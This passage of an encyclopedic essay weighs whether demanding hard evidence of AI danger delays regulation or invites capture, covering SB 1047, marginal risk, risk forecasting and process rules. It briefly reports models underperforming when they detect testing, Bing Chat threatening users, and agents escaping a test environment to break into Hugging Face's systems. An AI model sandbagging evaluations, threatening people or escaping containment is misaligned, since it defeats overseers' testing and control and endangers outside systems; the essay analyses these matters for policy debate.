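# Whether demanding hard evidence of AI danger leads governments to inaction or capture

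## What it means to demand hard evidence before regulating AI

Evidence-based AI policy is the view that rules for artificial intelligence, especially costly ones, should rest on scientific evidence that the technology is dangerous and that the rules would reduce the danger. Many researchers, officials and companies have adopted the phrase since 2024. Critics object to requiring such evidence before regulating, though few oppose using evidence. They argue that information about a new technology tends to come late and that the companies that sell it hold much of that information. Others worry instead that acting on alarm before there is evidence to support it will produce rules that mostly protect the biggest companies.

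### The fight over SB 1047

The argument took its present form in California. In late August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced. It targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the bill used the scale of training instead. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, along with expensive modified versions of them.

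Before training such a model, a developer would have needed security against theft and misuse, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it used a version of what the field calls marginal risk (the danger an AI system adds to existing tools). The developer could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the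 state's Attorney General, who could have sued over violations.

On 7 August, while the bill was still pending, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Discrimination and misinformation, she wrote, were already hurting people. She also objected that the standardised evaluations developers would need to tell whether a system could cause a critical harm did not exist yet, and that the bill relied on official guidance nobody had written. She expected developers to stop publishing open models (ones that anybody can download and build on) if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and smaller companies depend on those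 models.

A reply four days later, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), disputed several of her claims and called innovation and public safety complementary goals. Lofgren was not persuaded, and on 15 August she and seven other California House members wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill sorted models by cost and computing power and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wrote that a California approach "must be based on empirical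 evidence and science". According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he was already working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data.

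### What counts as evidence

Lofgren and Newsom used nearly the same words but were asking for different things. Lofgren's remark about mass casualties is about harm that has already been observed, and on that reading she was right. Even a commentary in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favoured regulation, conceded that no one had yet seen AI help amateurs design a bioweapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, but it objected that nobody should want to see this. If a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe and succeeds, there will never be a record of such catastrophes to cite as evidence for it.

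Newsom's "trajectory analysis" is a forecast of what models may do next, based on what they can do now. His warning about small specialised models was also a forecast, and he cited no study for it. Besides observed harm and forecasts, people in this debate appeal to experiments, where researchers compare outcomes under controlled conditions, for example by giving some novices a model's help with a task and others only a search engine. They also appeal to analogies, usually with tobacco, medicines or nuclear power, and increasingly to model evaluations.

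In a model evaluation, testers give a model tasks and measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. They might ask it expert questions about pathogens or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. Developers often summarize these tests in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its training and testing. Because the developer writes the card, outside readers mostly learn about the tests the developer chose to run and report.

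Evaluations are much better than guesswork, but they measure real-world danger only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and what happens in use. In one experiment it cites, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested. Completing a dangerous task in a test therefore shows that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

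The experts Newsom turned to when he vetoed SB 1047 delivered their report in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction, modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harm. They argue that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger, while the science of testing AI is too young for that. By this definition, the bill's supporters already had some evidence, though not necessarily enough.

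A demand for evidence can be about whether a regulation would work, as well as whether AI is dangerous. Lofgren's complaint about missing test standards and Newsom's about false security are doubts about the remedy. A person could be quite sure that frontier models are dangerous and still reject SB 1047 because no one had shown that its tests would catch the danger.

### How strong it must be, and who must supply it

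A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker acts on it. In an American civil case, a claim usually has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence can meet the first standard but not the second. AI policy has no settled equivalent. Neither Lofgren in her letter nor Newsom in his message said how probable a disaster would have to be, or how well supported that estimate would have to be, to justify a law.

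Some writers think the standard of evidence should depend on how heavy the rule is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an article by seventeen researchers who want a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for a lower standard for lighter rules. It is debatable how heavy SB 1047 was. It was hardly light, since it could block a release, but the commentary in Transformer read it as requiring companies to write and keep their own if-then commitments. These are promises, made in advance, to have named safeguards in place if a model shows a named capability. On that reading, the heavier duties would have applied only once a company's own tests had found such a capability.

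AI companies themselves have sometimes acted on a fairly low standard of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, even though nobody had proved that they would.

That example also raises the question of who bears the burden of proof, those who want a rule or those who want to release a product. Lofgren put it on legislators, who in her view should establish a danger before they pass a law. If enacted, SB 1047 would have put much of the burden on developers, requiring them to run tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and send the Attorney General a signed statement every year on the critical harms their model might cause.

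Even so, no developer would have had to convince an official before releasing anything. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported the bill as a bare minimum and stressed that it had no licensing regime. Developers would have had to produce evidence, but if the Attorney General thought a company had broken the law, the state would have had to prove it in court. Much of the heated argument over the bill came from people who treated the duty to produce evidence and the burden of proof as the same thing.

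### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers must decide about a new technology before there is strong scientific evidence of its benefits or risks. If they act early, they may adopt rules that are unnecessary, useless or even harmful, and hard to remove later. If they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. The report takes no side and recommends no policy. Governments started the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

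SB 1047 illustrates a drawback of acting early. Its threshold was based on the computing power used in training. Since then, developers have achieved large improvements by letting models use more computing power while working on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may weaken training-based thresholds. This strengthens Newsom's objection to using size as a yardstick, although the bill required a state agency to revise the threshold every year from 2027.

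Waiting for conclusive evidence is a problem because AI advances faster than governments legislate. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If a government starts drafting only once the evidence is conclusive, several new generations of models will have appeared by the time the law is in force.

Waiting for evidence is harder to defend because only some of it accumulates on its own. The 2026 edition describes the evidence as robust for harm from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. But developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or trade secrets. They also have internal systems more capable than any the public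 can use. Independent scientists can't easily repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. How much a government learns while it waits therefore depends partly on what the companies disclose, and the companies have a stake in whether it regulates.

### Two opposite kinds of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. He reasoned that a favourable rule is worth a great deal to each of a few firms but costs each voter very little, so only the firms organise.

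People now mostly use "capture" to mean that an industry has talked its regulators into writing weak rules or not enforcing the rules they have. Stigler was at least as interested in strong rules that restrict somebody else. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the American airline business and had protected the incumbents by not letting a single new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. In AI, the first kind of capture would look like a safety law with no real duties in it, and the second like a licence so expensive that only a handful of companies could hold one. The same company could want light duties for itself and high barriers to entry for others.

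Accusations of capture are easy to make because almost any outcome suits some company. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, so Newsom's veto suited them. If he had signed the bill and Lofgren had been right that open models would dry up, start-ups would have lost a free alternative to the big developers' products, which would also have suited some large companies.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has spent much of his career on this difficulty. His 2004 article on product approval, *Protection without Capture*, uses a formal model to show that companies that enter a market early can get better treatment even from a regulator that no one has captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with the historian David Moss, he argues that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry,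 and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. A rule that matches an industry's interests is not enough to prove capture. The veto of SB 1047 has not been shown to meet Carpenter's test. The companies lobbied, but Newsom's objection to the size threshold had some merit, regardless of who else raised it.

### Where the disagreement lies

Three positions run through the debate:

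- Governments should hold off on costly binding rules until there is strong evidence that AI systems are dangerous and that the rules would help.
- Too high a bar of this kind delays action that is needed and hands control to the companies that produce and pay for most of the evidence.
- Exaggerated danger is the likelier route to capture, because a frightened government will accept rules that only the incumbents can live with.

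People hold these views partly out of temperament and partly because they trust different institutions, but much of the disagreement is about facts. It matters whether smaller harms would warn of the worst dangers of AI, or whether those dangers would arrive with little notice. It also matters whether companies would disclose what they know without being legally required to, and how much a safety test's funding affects its result. Archives can often show whether past industries that asked for more proof had a point or were stalling. The large AI companies have lobbied for some rules and against others. The case for waiting assumes that governments will act once the evidence is in, so it depends heavily on whether they do.

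## The case for requiring strong evidence before binding rules

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers, most of them computer scientists at American universities, published a short proposal titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). In it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wanted a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal" policy because major laws might do more harm than good if legislators didn't clearly understand the risks.

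They still wanted governments to act. They supported transparency requirements for advanced models, thought a registry of capable models might help, and wanted early warning systems as soon as possible because they expected much riskier models in the near future. They also set four milestones toward firmer recommendations: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of the available policies, and a blueprint that matches responses to conditions.

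The blueprint is the most promising part. It would work like an if-then commitment for governments. People who disagree about the likelihood of a large AI cyberattack could still agree now on what to do if models reach a certain level of hacking skill.

The proposal leaves its central terms vague. The researchers don't say whether a "highly committal" law is one that costs a lot or one that is hard to repeal, or how high a standard of evidence they would require. Their one example of a commitment that they think came too early is the use of training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. They saw no solid evidence for the numbers chosen.

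### What a model adds to a search engine

This position relies heavily on marginal risk, the danger an AI system adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. Suppose people worry that a chatbot will explain how to make a biological weapon. A tester may get a correct explanation from it, but if a search engine turns up the same one, taking the chatbot off the market would do little to hinder a would-be attacker.

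To find the marginal risk, the tester must choose a type of attacker, such as people with no training in biology. One group tries to work out the procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and a similar group also gets the chatbot. The difference between their success rates is what the chatbot adds. If, hypothetically, 20 people in 100 succeed without it and 22 with it, the chatbot adds 2 percentage points, however fluent its answers are. If 60 succeed with it, the case for restricting it is much stronger.

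Even then, knowing a procedure is far from being able to carry it out, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose that only one in 100 people who have the right procedure could complete a weapon. Raising the share who have it from 20 to 60 percent would then raise the share who could complete a weapon from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, which triples the risk but adds less than half a percentage point. That small difference might be the sensible measure for an ordinary crime, but it might not be for a weapon that could start a pandemic. Subtracting one risk from the other does not settle how large a difference is too large.

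### Casado's defence of existing law

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing policy only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risks of other computer systems. He points out that governments have spent decades working out policies for such systems, on matters such as crimes against children and lawful interception, and that these policies already cover AI. Some attempts to go further, such as building backdoors into encryption, failed and may have weakened security.

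Casper and colleagues group Casado with the seventeen researchers, and Casado also appeals to expert support. But his standard is harder to meet. The researchers use "marginal risk" to mean an amount of added danger, while Casado uses it to mean a new class of risk that needs a fundamental change in policy. His example is internet worms. If AI made fraud ten times more common, the researchers would record a large marginal risk, but by Casado's definition there might be none, because laws against fraud already exist.

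Casado's evidence is mostly false alarms. Many people thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. These are fair reasons to discount confident warnings, but they are weak evidence about models that can do things GPT-2 couldn't. Casado also goes from saying that nobody has established the marginal risk to saying that AI appears "tremendously safe", which needs separate evidence.

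In December 2024, Casado could fairly write that the discussion was still mostly about hypotheticals. That is no longer true of cybersecurity. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Casado has at least been open about his own position, saying that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should be a voice in the debate without driving it (Fortune, 2024).

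### Probabilities with nothing to calibrate them

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some supporters of early rules rely on these estimates, because a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone would seem to justify almost any precaution. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor examine how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

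An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of events like human extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. AI has no comparable theory, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgment and differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and were offered money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

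Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chances of rare events. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. The two differ only on the rarest 1 percent of events, and only slightly there, so luck on the other events hides the difference.

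That number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1 percent. Around five of these events would happen, while the cautious forecaster's numbers imply ten. But at ten questions a day, 100,000 questions would still take 27 years. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't use a track record to decide whether to believe a forecaster who says 1 percent or one who says one in a million.

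But doubts about forecasts count against reassuring estimates as much as frightening ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to prevent disasters could accept everything they say about forecasting and still put the burden on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that they could hardly be confident of this if such risks are so hard to estimate.

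The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) opens with a departing Anthropic researcher's warning that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent.

### What early rules might cost

Supporters of this view worry most about rules that would require licences for powerful models or limit open ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they doubt it would work. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that the models anyone can download are only months behind the best.

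*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that many rules target the wrong place. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so controls on the model will either block honest users or miss the fraud. Email filters and browser warnings work better because they act where the attack happens.

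A restriction could also take useful tools from the people who need them. Programmers use automated tools to find security holes in their own software, and if a rule kept the best AI from them while a hostile government trained its own, they would be at a disadvantage. *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast episode from Andreessen Horowitz with the firm's Casado, adds that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open releases and drives developers to Chinese open models. The best historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

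Licensing could also concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build the most capable models, a flaw in one model could affect many products at once. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs, so a licence meant to reduce danger could also leave less independent evidence of it.

These are serious objections to licensing, but they have much less force against duties to publish test results or report accidents, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor support. They also concede that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI. They therefore can't oppose a rule by guessing at those benefits if they reject guesses about catastrophe as grounds for one, so their case against restrictions depends mainly on their argument from liberty.

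Their more recent writing relies on that argument openly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they say that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process, and a still stronger one if it does more than one of these. This scale is clearer than "highly committal", and it would have put SB 1047 somewhere in the middle, since the bill was precautionary and applied to developers but went through a legislature. They also accept that AI cyberattacks put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. In the longer run, they want governments to spend on resilience, which means better defences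 and faster recovery whatever the source of an attack.

### From waiting for evidence to producing it

In 2025 several of the seventeen researchers took a broader view of what governments could act on, in a California report that Newsom had commissioned. Bommasani was a lead writer of the report, and Fei-Fei Li, who also founded the AI company World Labs, helped lead it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also use the early internet as an example of when waiting was harmful. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses long before 1988, when a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines in a day. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its designers' early choices were very hard to undo.

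The nuclear example shows that a demand for observed harm would be too strict as a general rule, but it does not show how much a particular prediction about AI should count. Physicists could predict an explosion because they had a well-tested theory of fission, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks a theory of that kind. The California report also acknowledges that experts read the same partial evidence in very different ways.

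A month later, all seventeen researchers and three contributors to the California report published an article in *Science*. They acknowledged that people have used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and asked governments to help produce evidence faster. They recommended that governments encourage developers to have outsiders test models before release, require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the article, Bommasani said the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence.

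This was partly a change of emphasis, since the 2024 proposal had also favoured transparency requirements. But the change makes the position much harder to use against all binding rules, because a government can't wait for evidence that only a binding rule would produce. Singer and colleagues, including two others who co-wrote the *Science* article, now describe California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies.

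### How anyone would meet the standard

A demand for evidence is fair only if someone can meet it. Marginal risk is easiest to measure when a person uses a model to do something people already do, because a developer can compare volunteers' results with and without the model before release. Even there, Bommasani and colleagues found no common standards for measuring how much AI augments human abilities. For safety, the volunteers also attempt harmless substitutes for the real task, so someone still has to estimate how their results translate into attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is hard to ascertain AI's risks before deployment, and they say very little is known about how criminals use it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to see the marginal risk before accepting a rule about releases.

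The answer also depends on what a new model is compared with. If testers always compare it with the previous model, ten releases that each add 2 percentage points will all look negligible, though together they add 20. Comparing every model with the search engines people had before chatbots avoids this problem.

Some dangers can't be assessed by measuring how much AI helps a human user. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* recounts a September 2026 panel where researchers discussed an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker had asked for help, so testers could not have compared an attacker's chances using AI with their chances using a search engine. The panellists thought that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the science needed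 to understand them. If they are right, the evidence may fall further behind while governments wait for it.

The people who ask for strong evidence have also said little about how much would be enough. The seventeen researchers proposed a blueprint but didn't fill in the details. Casado wants "a reasonable understanding" of marginal risk, which is vague. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest by naming things to watch, such as how fast people adopt AI for important tasks and whether it helps attackers more than defenders, but they don't give a level at which they would change their minds. In their 2026 essay, they challenge supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. Those supporters could reasonably ask Narayanan and Kapoor at what point they would start to accept such measures.

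AI companies are more specific. The California report quotes a Google threshold for models that could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more, and an Anthropic threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both are rough, and each company judges for itself whether a model has reached its threshold. Still, a legislature could write the first entry in the blueprint by pairing either threshold with a response.

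## The case that the requirement delays action and hides some dangers

A legislature can act on a threshold like these only if somebody tests the models and reports the results honestly. Casper and colleagues, three computer scientists, doubt that this will happen by itself. They call evidence indispensable, but they object to treating the evidence researchers happen to have produced so far as a fair sample of what there is to know. Their argument runs roughly like this:

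1. Researchers and companies choose which AI risks to study and which results to publish, and their interests and habits shape those choices.
2. Some kinds of danger therefore leave much less evidence than others that are just as serious.
3. A government that acts only on strong evidence will keep neglecting those dangers.
4. Companies hold much of the missing evidence, and many won't record or release it unless a rule makes them.
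5. If the government also wants strong evidence before it adopts such a rule, it cuts off the evidence it is waiting for.
6. Governments should therefore adopt rules that produce evidence now, without holding those rules to a high standard of evidence.

The claims about bias and circularity are independent. Someone who thinks AI researchers are perfectly fair could still accept that a government learns nothing from test results a company doesn't share. But neither claim shows which neglected dangers are real. A danger can also leave little evidence because it is small or imaginary, so the argument supports investigating neglected dangers much more than it supports assuming they are severe.

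### Six sources of bias

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, and users found that it sometimes became hostile and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind it. Casper and colleagues call this selective disclosure. Such a report would have helped other researchers but not Microsoft's public relations.

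Companies have since become less open by at least one measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of that drop comes from stricter criteria and from newly added companies, two of which scored only 14. The fall in cooperation is harder to explain away. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30 percent in 2025.

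Some effects are also hard to measure. It is easy to train a model not to insult a demographic group and to check that it doesn't. But the same model may associate some groups with worse jobs or traits, which is much harder to detect. Safety tests can also mislead. One study that Casper and colleagues cite found that scores on many of these tests mostly tracked a model's general ability, so a more capable model could look safer without being safer.

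They also worry about who does the research. People from a handful of countries build most AI systems and tend to test for the kinds of unfairness they know. In the West that often means race and gender, while in India a tester would also need to consider caste, religion and 22 official languages. Testing for these other kinds of unfairness can close the gap. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2022 paper on India which found that models that judge a text's sentiment reacted to regional, religious and caste identities.

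The evidence about the field's values is weaker. Researchers who read 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found far more emphasis on technical performance than on user rights and ethical principles. According to Hiscott, only 2 percent of the papers mentioned any negative potential of the technology. But someone writing about a faster algorithm has little reason to discuss harm, and nearly all of the papers predate the current kind of AI system. Safety research has since become a speciality of its own.

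The sixth bias comes from industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that companies sometimes engage in "safety washing", presenting work as a safety advance when it does nothing special for safety. The conference figures show that companies do a lot of the research, but not that they distort it.

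### Nine flights before Challenger

The remaining bias is against dangers without precedent. A dam or an oil rig may work for years, and its good record reassures people until it fails. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it was lost in January 1986. They write that these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, gave warnings about the O-rings on the evening before the launch. These seals kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 degrees, and on that flight gas had blown past a seal and left jet-black grease behind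 it. The engineers recommended not launching below 53 degrees.

NASA managers disputed this. The engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour and came back recommending a launch. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, later testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, however, its staff had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

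So there was evidence of danger, but the burden of proof had moved to the people who were worried. NASA's senior managers also did not know that the engineers still opposed the launch, or that a project manager had waived a restriction on the seals six times in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

This makes Challenger a good example of what can happen when a cautious person has to prove that something will fail, though not of a danger that gave no warning. It is still a single case, and people remember it because the engineers were right. Presidential commissions don't investigate launches that went well despite an engineer's objections, so we can't use Challenger to estimate how often such objections are correct.

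### The seventeen researchers' company ties

Casper and colleagues also accuse the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal of failing to disclose conflicts of interest. The original text, dated 24 September 2024, gave only academic affiliations. According to the critics, five of the seventeen also had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. In October 2024 the seventeen added a disclaimer that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece gave only their personal views, but they didn't name the companies.

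The same researchers listed their company ties when they published their article in *Science* in July 2025. The list includes three of the five people the critics had identified: Fei-Fei Li, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. It also includes four of the original seventeen whom the critics had not mentioned. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song were both at the start-up Virtue AI. The other two people the critics had identified, Joelle Pineau and Gaël Varoquaux, are not on the list. People change jobs, so the 2025 list doesn't show whether the count for 2024 was right.

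The critics were right that readers in 2024 should have had this information. A legislator might reasonably read a call for caution about heavy regulation differently after learning that some signatories worked for companies such regulation could affect. The seventeen seem to accept the principle, since in their *Science* article they call for outside testers to disclose whether developers pay them. But the critics go too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden". A Meta vice president's job is public knowledge, and nothing shows that anyone left out the affiliations to mislead readers.

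Ties to a company do not refute an argument either. Conflicts of interest matter most when readers have to take someone's word for something, such as the results of an experiment. The 2024 proposal reports no experiments, and anyone can judge its reasons without knowing who employs the people who signed it. By the critics' own count, twelve of those people had no such ties. The transparency requirements it favoured could also have applied to some of the companies involved.

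### Rules on process and rules on substance

Casper and colleagues connect missing evidence to regulation by dividing rules into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

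A government that doesn't know whether an ingredient is harmful has some reason to hold off on banning it, because it might be harmless. But the same ignorance is a reason to require a label, which provides information. Similarly, a government that is unsure whether AI models are dangerous might postpone a ban on releasing them, but it should want developers to assess the risks and report what they find. The critics list 15 objectives of this kind.

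Voluntary reporting may not be enough, because a company that looks for dangers and records them can end up worse off than one that doesn't look. If an engineer writes an email about a possible defect, a lawyer may later use it against the company in court, so lawyers ordinarily advise companies to be careful about what they put in writing. A legal duty to document risks would reduce the advantage of not looking, particularly if courts could compare different developers' records.

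The two kinds of rule are harder to separate in AI than in food. A requirement to have an outsider test a model and publish the results is clearly a process rule. If the developer may not release the model until the tester approves it, the rule still describes a procedure, but it also determines which models people can use. SB 1047's requirements for safety protocols, audits and incident reports were process rules, but its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was substantive. The argument from ignorance supports the process rules, which made up most of the bill, but not the ban.

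### Whether process rules are cheap

The argument is strongest if process rules place little burden on companies. Casper and colleagues say that these rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome items on their list, such as risk assessments. This is a good response to concerns about burden for those three companies, but a small firm may have made no such plans.

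*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both cover the whole Act, which also contains outright bans, and the 17 percent figure dates from 2021, three years before the Act took effect. They are at best a rough guide to what reporting duties cost. But they do show how compliance can add proportionally more to the cost of cheaper models, since €400,000 is 40 percent of the cost of a €1 million model and 0.4 percent of the cost of a €100 million one.

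Lawmakers can spare small developers by applying a rule only above a certain level of cost or computing power. The seventeen researchers object to such thresholds, but Casper and colleagues reply that a badly placed threshold for a process rule only makes some companies do paperwork they could have skipped. That reply is persuasive for registering a model, which takes little work, but less persuasive for an independent risk assessment, which could take skilled staff weeks and delay a release.

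A rule that costs companies little can also fail to produce much evidence. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear path to enforcing it and identifies penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. Disclosure may invite a much more expensive copyright or privacy case, so a developer may rationally stay silent. The EU can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking its transparency rules, which gives them a much stronger reason to comply but also makes the rules more burdensome. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws in the EU, California and South Korea would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

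Opponents also fear that reporting duties will lead to bans. The critics answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That answer is strong as long as lawmakers read the information correctly, but they could overreact to one alarming test result, and Bommasani and colleagues warn in their California report that early governance choices can shape policy for a long time.

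### Evidence that exaggerates danger

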